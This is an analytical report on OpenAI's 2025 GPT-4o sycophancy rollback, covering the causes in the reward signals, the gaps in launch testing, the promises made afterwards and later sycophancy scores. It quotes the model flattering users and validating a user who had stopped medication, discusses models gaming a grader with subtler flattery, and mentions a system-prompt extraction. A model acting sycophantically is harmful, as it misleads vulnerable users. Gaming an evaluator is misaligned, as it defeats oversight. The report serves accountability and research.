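# OpenAI's launch and evaluation changes after the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

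## What went wrong with the April 2025 update

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April and began rolling it back on 28 April. The company published two explanations. In the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it conceded that the update had not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

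Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In one example from the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In a more serious case, reported in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". At least one user whose paranoid ideas ChatGPT praised was only pretending to hold them, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), though the model had no way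 to detect this.

A model should agree with true claims, and it can rightly sympathise with someone who has had a bad day. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore counts agreement as sycophancy only when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. This makes sycophancy harder to test for than arithmetic, because the tester must first decide whether the user was right.

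OpenAI had already ruled out this behaviour in its Model Spec, the published statement of how its models should behave. It included the instruction "don't be sycophantic" and called for "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that the model plainly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted. Nobody at OpenAI has defended the April behaviour as intended. The dispute is over how a model so far from the specification got through training and review, and what the staff knew when they released it.

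### From rollout to explanation

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to roll out the new GPT-4o. |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout finishes. Chief executive Sam Altman announces it on X. |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as expected. Late that night it changes the system prompt. |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback to the previous version begins. It takes about 24 hours. |
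| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first, short explanation. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the fuller account, with a list of promised changes. |

Altman advertised the update as having "improved both intelligence and personality", but he soon admitted publicly that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering people), as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 26 April. Before the weekend was over, he had acknowledged the problem more fully and promised fixes, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*. In a 29 April post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), he wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users some hours later.

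The Sunday-night change led some people to wrongly blame the model's earlier system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted the text from before and after the change, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison. The old prompt included the instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the new one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said at the time that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase had not caused the problem, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. At the end of July, Georgetown Law was still listing McLaughlin's remark among the causes.

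The sycophancy came from the model's training, and the new prompt was a stopgap to reduce it while engineers restored the old model. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's model behaviour team, told Reddit users just after the rollback that system prompts are too blunt a tool to control something as subtle as how a model disagrees.

### How a new reward signal tipped the balance

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch there in May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers started with a base model trained on a large body of text and fine-tuned it on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scored them, and the engineers adjusted the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

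A reward signal is a score for an answer. OpenAI uses several, for correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The company wrote that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour, but it gave no formula or weights. The simplest way to picture this is as a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where R is the answer's total reward, each r is one signal's score and each w is that signal's weight.

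The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and the other changes together had weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy down. This can happen even if the primary signal itself stays the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on expected thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2 and the primary signal 0.8, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.66. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64. Above a thumbs weight of roughly 0.29, training pushes the model towards flattery.

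The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's second point, which concerns combining changes. Its engineers test many small adjustments separately and then merge them into one model. The April candidates included fresher data and changes to memory as well as the feedback signal. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. In the example, a thumbs weight of 0.2 leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.06. If two further changes each add 0.04 to the flattering answer's total, each of the three changes passes a test by itself, and so does the thumbs signal with either of the others. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.02.

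OpenAI's staff have at other times given simpler explanations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined the update that Monday concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In a podcast that OpenAI (2025) released on 1 July, with its research chief Mark Chen and the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, as guests, the explanation was again that training for thumbs-up can make a model more sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly". In its first public explanation, OpenAI had also cited only too much attention to short-term feedback. These explanations are compatible with the account of 2 May but lack its hedges, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the feedback signal from that of the other changes.

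It is not entirely clear how new the signal from thumbs ratings was. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that ratings ChatGPT had collected for a couple of years were apparently only now influencing the model in this way. Three days earlier, OpenAI had described learning from thumbs ratings as part of how it generally teaches its models. The ratings may have entered training by some other route before April, but neither explanation settles this.

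People reward flattery somewhat, but unevenly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 12,759 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. The winning answer was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time. In about half of the cases, the two were equally agreeable. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of agreement grew to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often for the same kind of claim. These votes compare two answers, while a thumbs rating judges only one, but the pattern fits OpenAI's cautious statement that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

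*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger challenge to the simple explanation that user ratings caused GPT-4o's sycophancy. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using copies that the developers had released from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any training on human preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. If OpenAI's models are at all similar, much of GPT-4o's sycophancy was present before it was trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

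That finding does not rule out the feedback signal as a cause. Yang and colleagues studied where a model's ordinary level of sycophancy comes from, not why one version was so much worse than the version before it, and no model in their study had learned from ratings in a live product. An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is closer to the April case. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning against grading instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with copies trained against instructions that played those values down. After 1,000 steps, training that stressed the values led to inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and it comes from an automated grader using values that the researchers had picked as likely to produce it. Still, it shows that changing what the reward favours can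 by itself change how sycophantic a model is.

Memory, the feature that carries details about a user from one ChatGPT conversation to the next, may also have contributed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April list a change to when GPT-4o saves memories. OpenAI said it had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence "that it broadly increases it". Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, while a long stretch of unrelated analytical text lowered it a little. The profiles were synthetic, and ChatGPT's memory may select and place details differently, so the result doesn't show how much memory mattered in April. It does make a general effect more likely than OpenAI's wording suggested.

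### The checks before launch

A candidate model went through four kinds of check in the spring of 2025.

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test the model's answers to prepared sets of messages without involving live users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI used the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. The April update's results "generally looked good", including those on behaviour, but none of the evaluations was a launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on or attachment to the chatbot), but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to public test sets for sycophancy that anyone could have downloaded.

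In expert spot checks, which OpenAI's staff also call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk with a candidate model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI says the checks are meant to catch what automated tests and user trials might miss. The designers know the Model Spec well, but they also rely on taste, and a judgment of taste is easy to set aside when the other results are good.

OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning that a failure could stop a release. These evaluations dealt mostly with the harm a malicious user might do with the model's help, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It tested for hallucination (confident invention) and deception too, but had used those tests more to track progress than to hold back a launch. Potentially frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, went through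 further tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and through red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. The problem in April, a chatbot telling well-meaning users what they wanted to hear, fell outside the main focus of these checks.

The last check was an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The April model did well, as it was almost bound to, because the engineers had just trained it to earn thumbs-up and the test counted them. A measure used as a training target is poor evidence that the training went right, because a model that has learned to please its raters will score at least as well on it as one that has learned to help them.

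Averages can also hide problems that few users notice. On the podcast, one of OpenAI's two guests said that only a small fraction of "power users" had flagged the sycophancy and that many ordinary users had not noticed it. He offered this as a sign that the company had caught the problem early. It also helps explain why the trial missed it. A dangerous answer to one person in distress barely changes an average score, and if that person likes the answer, the score rises.

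OpenAI still has not published the update's scores on any of these checks. It publishes a system card, which reports a model's safety tests, for what it calls "big new launches", and it had expected the April update to be fairly subtle.

### The decision to launch HH

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B test results "based only on the subjective flags of the ...". OpenAI said it launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried the model. Within days, it called the decision "the wrong call".

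Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed the same choice from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. They reported that engineers built many slightly different versions of GPT-4o and A/B tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. A member of the team told the reporters that it had found HH "off" because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user too lavishly. Three employees said that the team had opened an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The company still released HH, and the reporters concluded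 that performance metrics had outweighed the vibe check.

In both accounts, the metrics were good, the people who had talked with the model were uneasy, and the company went with the metrics. Both also use the word "off," which suggests that OpenAI and the reporters' source are describing the same check.

The two accounts differ on how well the objectors understood the problem. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing" and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. This suggests that the testers had not identified sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with the Slack channel on sycophancy that the reporters place before the launch. The two statements could both be literally true, since OpenAI acknowledged in the same passage that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and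 a chat channel may not count as "hands-on testing". But the difference matters for the remedy. If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI mainly lacked a test for sycophancy and could fix that by adding one. If the team responsible for the model's tone had identified the problem and been overruled, a new test would help only to the extent that the people who decide on launches are prepared to act on a bad result.

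The accounts also differ on what weighed against the objection. OpenAI wrote that users liked the model. The employees added that users came back to it, and by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick for Turley's product team. OpenAI's account omits this but doesn't contradict it, since its list of A/B measures includes "usage patterns". On the podcast, OpenAI said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT but does care about long-term retention, because someone still returning after three months must be getting something of value. That inference is weakest for a sycophantic model, since people may return for flattery as reliably as for good advice.

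The newspaper's account of these points is more detailed than OpenAI's and, on the whole, more persuasive. Its claims about HH rest on few sources (four people for the return rate, three for the channel and one for the team's verdict), and former employees may hold grudges. But OpenAI wrote its account within a week of an embarrassing episode, and nothing in it rules out what the employees said. Neither account names the person who approved the release. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who that was and what threshold the update had to meet.

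### The version that came back

On 29 April, OpenAI told users that they were now on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". That version, which staff called GG, was more balanced than HH, the April update it replaced. GG dated from late March, and the release notes for 27 March describe it as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". But Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an even older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

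The rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy, but the rest remained in the default model, which hundreds of millions of people used. The problem had appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Those conversations took place on versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI never withdrew as faulty. GPT-4o stayed the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

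## What OpenAI promised and how each promise can be checked

On 29 April 2025, OpenAI wrote mainly about how it would train ChatGPT and what choices it would give users. Three days later, it turned to how it would test and approve new models. OpenAI listed six changes:

1. It will explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can stop a release, even if they are hard to measure and the A/B test looks good.
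2. In some cases, it will add an alpha phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
3. It will give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
4. It will improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
5. It will test more fully whether models follow the Model Spec. It already had extensive tests in areas such as privacy and disallowed content.
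6. It will announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and explain their known limitations.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it was "integrating sycophancy evaluations" into its deployment process. This is the most concrete promise because it concerns one identifiable kind of test.

OpenAI's earlier promises were less specific. It said that it was changing how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and that users would be able to choose among several default personalities and steer ChatGPT with feedback during a conversation. It was also "exploring" ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour.

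None of the six changes of 2 May restricts how OpenAI trains its models. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal, and argued that it should use them only to assess models. The closest OpenAI came to such a restriction was its statement about long-term satisfaction, which it did not define. If it counts returning users as satisfied, flattery could still score well. OpenAI could therefore keep all six promises while training a model towards flattery, and rely on its checks to catch the result.

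### How firm the wording is

OpenAI's firmest promise is "we commit to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals". A proxy measurement is an indirect score for something OpenAI cannot yet measure well. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* stated the promise more flatly, under the heading "Behavioral issues will block future launches". But in the same list item, OpenAI also wrote that it would "formally consider" behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch and weigh qualitative signals alongside quantitative ones. OpenAI could do both and still launch a model despite objections, as it did in April.

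Mowshowitz first complained that he saw no specific commitment not to repeat the wrong call, then accepted that the blocking promise gave testers a kind of veto. He wanted a stronger commitment than OpenAI made, under which a model that expert testers collectively think feels wrong would not launch until someone convinced them otherwise. The most reasonable reading of OpenAI's promise is that a tester's objection can now stop a launch by itself, but won't always do so. On that reading, releasing one model despite a tester's unease would not break the promise, but a long run of releases in which no objection ever prevailed would suggest that the promise meant little.

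OpenAI's wording on announcements also varies. In its list of changes, it promised to communicate about updates "whether 'subtle' or not". In the lessons at the end of the post, it wrote "we'll try to communicate even subtle changes that can meaningfully change" how people use ChatGPT. In the second version, OpenAI promises only to try, and it gets to decide which changes are meaningful. The first is the fairer standard because it comes from the list of what the company said it would do.

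The alpha phase is the least binding of the six promises. OpenAI "plan[s] on" it "in some cases", so a single trial of a single model would satisfy the wording. Mowshowitz warned that an alpha is in many respects a release, and that OpenAI should not start one with a model it would not otherwise launch. If the company follows that advice, an alpha can catch only what its earlier checks missed. An alpha could still be useful because volunteers can explain what bothers them, while an A/B test records only ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

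The remaining promises are hard to check because they lack a baseline. OpenAI has never published how much weight spot checks had before, so nobody outside the company can show that they now have more. It also promised to improve its evaluations but didn't set a failing score for any of them, and without one a bad result doesn't stop a launch. Steven Adler, who once led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, raised a related question in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) when he asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown even if OpenAI had run them.

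On the Model Spec, OpenAI said only that it was working to improve its confidence in areas it had not yet covered. It could easily have promised something more exact. Mowshowitz and Adler, whom he quotes, both wanted tests for everything in the specification. An outsider could check whether such tests existed by listing the specification's instructions and looking for a test of each.

### Promises without an owner

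Willison (2025) compared the post to a good outage postmortem, in which engineers explain why a service failed. Postmortems often end with a list of repairs, each with an owner and a due date. OpenAI's promises have no owners, due dates, thresholds, or outside checks. The closest thing to a deadline is OpenAI's statement that it was working "quickly" on better tests.

OpenAI already had a more exact procedure for its most severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it had updated ten days before the April rollout finished. Under the framework, staff test covered models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They compare the results with written thresholds, such as whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to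 do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to launch, and the board can reverse that decision. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for deploying the model.

Sycophancy does not fit this procedure well. OpenAI routinely tracks a risk only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic losses on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars, and only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that slowly deepens one person's delusion does not meet those criteria. In the same update, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would handle that risk through the Model Spec and other policies. So when OpenAI promised in May to treat behaviour problems as launch-blocking "like we do other safety risks", it had no comparable published procedure for doing so.

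Even the more formal procedure, the Preparedness Framework, leaves OpenAI considerable discretion. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework allows, encourages, requests or demands. They found requests to evaluate a few risks but no demands. The framework only allows evaluation of "overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to emotional reliance. The chief executive can also reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without the group.

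The absence of demands is not surprising, because Coggins and colleagues use that word only for rules that nobody can work around, and a company can work around almost any policy it writes for itself. Their distinction between requesting and allowing is more useful here. The promise to block launches is a request to OpenAI's own reviewers, while the alpha phase is little more than permission. The framework still has one advantage over the May promises because it identifies who makes the final decision, so others can ask that person for reasons.

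A promise with no named owner depends on whoever is responsible for the work at the time. Later in 2025, OpenAI folded the Model Behavior team, whose objection had not prevailed in April, into the larger group that refines models after their initial training, according to KnowTechie's *OpenAI reshuffles AI personality team, starts new OAI Labs*. The team had about 14 researchers, and its founding leader, Joanne Jang, moved to a new project. Its members may have gained influence by working closer to training, or lost some independence from the people whose models they judge. By August 2026, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had left, as Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Successors can carry on the work, but OpenAI has not said publicly which of them are responsible for keeping the promises.

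### Kept, diluted or overtaken

A promise is kept if OpenAI visibly continues the promised practice. It is diluted if OpenAI continues the practice in a weaker or narrower form, such as testing major models for sycophancy but not smaller updates. It is overtaken if another rule, risk or product change has replaced it.

OpenAI bears the burden of proof because a practice must be publicly visible to count. If the company does what it promised but leaves no public evidence, the promise counts as neither kept nor broken. Continuity matters because a company can run a new test once and drop it, or change it so much that the results can't be compared. Georgetown Law (2025) raised this concern in November about OpenAI's later estimates of problematic conversations. The company had not explained its method in detail or committed to regular updates, and it warned that future figures might not be comparable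 with past ones.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). This framework does not replace the promise to test for sycophancy before launch, because its section on "harmful manipulation" deals with influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

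In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made vague pledges checkable by splitting eight commitments that AI companies had made to the US government into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then looked for public evidence that 16 companies had met each indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately and at first agreed on about 76%. Vague wording was a main cause of disagreement. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points. Two of the five points it missed were for reporting its models' limitations and for empowering its trust and safety teams. These indicators resemble its later promises to explain known limitations and listen more to testers.

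The researchers used only what companies had published by the end of 2024. That is fair for ranking companies, since each controls its own disclosures, but it would be too narrow here because the fullest account of the April decision came from employees who talked to reporters. The table below therefore allows evidence from journalists, court records and outside tests as well as from OpenAI.

| Promise | What would show it kept | What would show it diluted | What only insiders can know |
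|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of behaviour, with power to block | OpenAI describes a behaviour review for each launch and delays or changes some models because of it | It reviews only major models, or reports bad results and launches anyway without giving reasons | Which launches it blocked, who decided and which objections they overruled |
| Opt-in alpha phase | Volunteers regularly try models before launch | Alphas are rare or open to only a narrow group | Whether volunteers' comments changed a model |
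| More weight for spot checks | OpenAI reports what testers noticed and how it responded | It reports only scores | How strongly testers objected, and to whom |
| Better offline evaluations and A/B tests | It publishes new tests, and its A/B tests measure more than approval and use | It adds a few tests but judges A/B trials as before | A/B results and their influence on the decision |
| Better tests of adherence to the Model Spec | It regularly publishes results across the whole specification | It publishes results for selected parts | Which instructions it leaves untested |
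| Announcement of all updates, with limitations | Release notes cover every update and explain its known weaknesses | Notes omit small updates, or mention only improvements | Which changes it made without notice, and which weaknesses it knew about |
| Sycophancy evaluations before deployment | It publishes comparable scores for each new model | It skips some models or keeps changing the method | The failing score and any unpublished results |
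| Weight on long-term satisfaction | It defines the measure and explains its role in training | It treats frequent return as satisfaction | The reward signals and their weights |
| More user control | Users can choose personalities and correct ChatGPT as they talk | Settings change little or cover only some models | How each setting affects sycophancy in internal tests |
| Wider, democratic feedback | It consults a broad public and shows what it changed | It collects views but shows no effect | How much those views counted against other goals |

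### What silence can prove

New tests are most likely to be disclosed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects the company's system cards and addenda for some updates. For instance, OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-5.1 system card* that it had added mental health and emotional reliance to its review before deployment. But OpenAI does not publish everything, so a missing report does not prove that a test wasn't run. When the company opened a public hub for its safety evaluations, it said that it was sharing "a subset" of the results, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*.

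The more of its tests OpenAI publishes, the more strongly a missing report suggests that it didn't run a test. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 1 in 2 chance that the company ran a certain test, and then finds no report of it. If OpenAI publishes nine in ten of the tests it runs, the chance that it ran this one falls to 1 in 11. If it publishes only half, the chance falls to 1 in 3. The actual share is unknown, and it probably differs between a major launch and a small update.

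A published test also doesn't prove that a bad result could stop a release, as OpenAI's earlier tests for hallucination and deception illustrate. The company describes the evaluations on its hub as "one part of our decision-making", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. To judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to block launches, an outsider would need to know what else the company considered and which factors decided the outcome.

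That promise is especially hard to verify because OpenAI did not commit to announcing the launches it blocks. If it never announces them, the public record looks the same whether it blocked ten launches or none. Even inside the company, it can be unclear whether a decision to drop a model counts as blocking a launch or as ordinary development. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers discarded most of the candidates for the April update. If OpenAI had listened to its testers and discarded HH as well, the public would probably never have heard of HH or of the objection to it.

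Failures are easier to see, but they don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise to block launches. A sycophantic model could reach users because OpenAI ignored a warning, which would break the promise, or because nobody noticed the problem, which would not. The company acknowledged in May that its evaluations "won't catch everything". To tell which happened, outsiders need evidence of what the testers reported before the launch and what the decision-makers did with it. For the April update, OpenAI provided some of that evidence within a week, and its employees provided more seven months later.

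In July 2025, Georgetown Law concluded that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had carried out its corrective actions. The company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part and what they would have done anyway. They accept that companies have good reasons to withhold some information, especially about security. Those reasons would hardly apply to a yearly count of launches OpenAI delayed or cancelled because of a model's behaviour, with a one-sentence reason for each.

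## How OpenAI has tested for sycophancy since the rollback

OpenAI published sycophancy scores when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, just over three months after the rollback. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) deals mainly with two models: gpt-5-main, the fast successor to GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before answering. Both scored much better than GPT-4o. Over the next thirteen months, OpenAI published at least seven system cards and addenda whose safety sections contain no sycophancy score. They do contain new tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people in mental distress. Those tests cover some of the most dangerous forms of sycophancy, but a model that flatters its users can still pass them.

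### The GPT-5 scores

In April, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt as a stopgap. When it trained GPT-5, it scored the model's answers for sycophancy, using conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. It made the score part of the total reward, which lowered the reward for flattering answers.

The earlier hypothetical numbers for the April update show how such a term could work. With a thumbs weight of 0.4, the flattering answer scored 0.72 and the candid one 0.64. If a grader gives the flattering answer a sycophancy score of 0.5 and the candid one 0.05, and the engineers subtract k times that score, the totals become 0.72 − 0.5k and 0.64 − 0.05k. The candid answer then wins when k is above about 0.18. OpenAI could therefore keep thumbs ratings in training and still push a model away from flattery, as long as the penalty is large enough and the grader is accurate. It did not publish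 the size of the penalty. GPT-5 also uses users' preferences elsewhere: the router that picks a model for each message is trained partly on "preference rates for responses".

OpenAI tested gpt-5-main for sycophancy in two ways. Its offline evaluation used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a sycophantic answer. Its online measurement estimated how often sycophancy occurred in real conversations. OpenAI took a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and compared gpt-5-main with the latest GPT-4o.

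| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Offline change from GPT-4o | Online change from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −64% | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | −72% | Not given |

The 64% fall is (0.145 − 0.052) / 0.145. OpenAI described the same result as "nearly 3x better", since 0.145 is 2.8 times 0.052.

The two methods agree, which is good evidence of a real improvement. OpenAI chose the offline messages because they might provoke sycophancy, while the online sample came from ordinary use. If the model had only learned to handle messages like the offline ones, sycophancy would probably have fallen much less in the online sample.

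### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not explain the scale on which GPT-4o scored 0.145. If the score is the share of answers graded sycophantic, GPT-4o was sycophantic in about one answer in seven. If it is an average severity, it could come from mild flattery in most answers or extreme flattery in a few. The difference between mild and extreme flattery matters because the worst harm in April came from extreme answers to a small number of people.

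The card's section on sycophancy also has no grading rubric and does not identify the grader. A rubric would show how OpenAI distinguishes sycophancy from warranted agreement, which is the hardest part of the measurement. The same card describes its hallucination grading in enough detail for readers to challenge OpenAI's conclusion. A model with web access checked the factual claims, people independently judged the same claims, and the two agreed 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the model tended to catch more errors than the people did.

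The online results give only relative changes, so they don't show how common sycophancy was before or after. A 69% fall could take the rate from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%.

The precision of the measured fall also depends on the sample size. If GPT-4o's true rate was 1% and OpenAI sampled 10,000 answers from each model, it would expect about 100 sycophantic answers from GPT-4o and 31 from gpt-5-main, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from about 54% to 79%. With 1,000 answers from each, the counts would be about 10 and 3, and the interval would include zero. OpenAI called the measurement preliminary but gave no interval.

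OpenAI has published an absolute rate for deception, a related problem. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the December card for GPT-5.2, estimated from large samples of A/B-test traffic that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time. So OpenAI has no general rule against disclosing such figures before or at a launch.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the August version of GPT-4o, not with the April update it had rolled back. A score for that update would be the most useful addition, because it would show whether the new test could have caught the original failure. A score of 0.5, for example, would have let OpenAI argue that a launch test would have stopped the update, while 0.16 would have meant the test was too weak for its main purpose. OpenAI is willing to test old models, as it did that October with its new mental health tests.

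### Training on a score and then reporting it

The April A/B test failed partly because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings as evidence of quality. The GPT-5 results are open to a similar objection, since OpenAI trained the model to lower a sycophancy score and then reported that a sycophancy score had fallen.

To see how this could mislead, take k = 0.2 in the example above. The candid answer now wins by 0.63 to 0.62. But suppose the model stops calling a bad plan brilliant and flatters more subtly, by helping the user carry it out without mentioning the flaws. Users like this just as much, but the grader detects only half of the problem and gives it 0.25. This answer's total is 0.67, the highest of the three, so training would favour it. The measured level of sycophancy would be half that of the open flattery, but the user would get equally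 bad advice.

OpenAI recognises this kind of problem in other tests. Longer answers can score higher on HealthBench, its test of health advice, simply by covering more of the grading criteria, so OpenAI adjusted the scores for length in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI warned that its tests for malicious instructions hidden in emails and other tools came from the same data as the training. Good results on them did not show that the model could resist new attacks. OpenAI gave no such information about the sycophancy test, so outsiders do not know whether its messages or grader were also used in training.

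The online result is the best reply to the objection. Sycophancy fell at least as much among real users as on the fixed messages, even though real users bring topics and phrasings that no training set fully covers. gpt-5-main is therefore unlikely to have merely memorised how to answer the test. It would also be odd to blame OpenAI for training against sycophancy, since leaving the score out of training would have kept the test cleaner but left users with a more sycophantic model.

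This reply addresses the concern about the messages better than the concern about the grader. If the same grader scored both the training answers and the online sample, any flattery it failed to detect would be missing from both results. An independent grader would be a better check, and outside researchers have since tested ChatGPT with their own graders.

OpenAI now reports how some of its tests for other behaviours relate to training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies tests that OpenAI built after the model finished training, including one on whether the model respects warnings at work. For its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker that was not used in training. Doing the same for sycophancy would answer most of the objection.

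### New tests for distress and dependence

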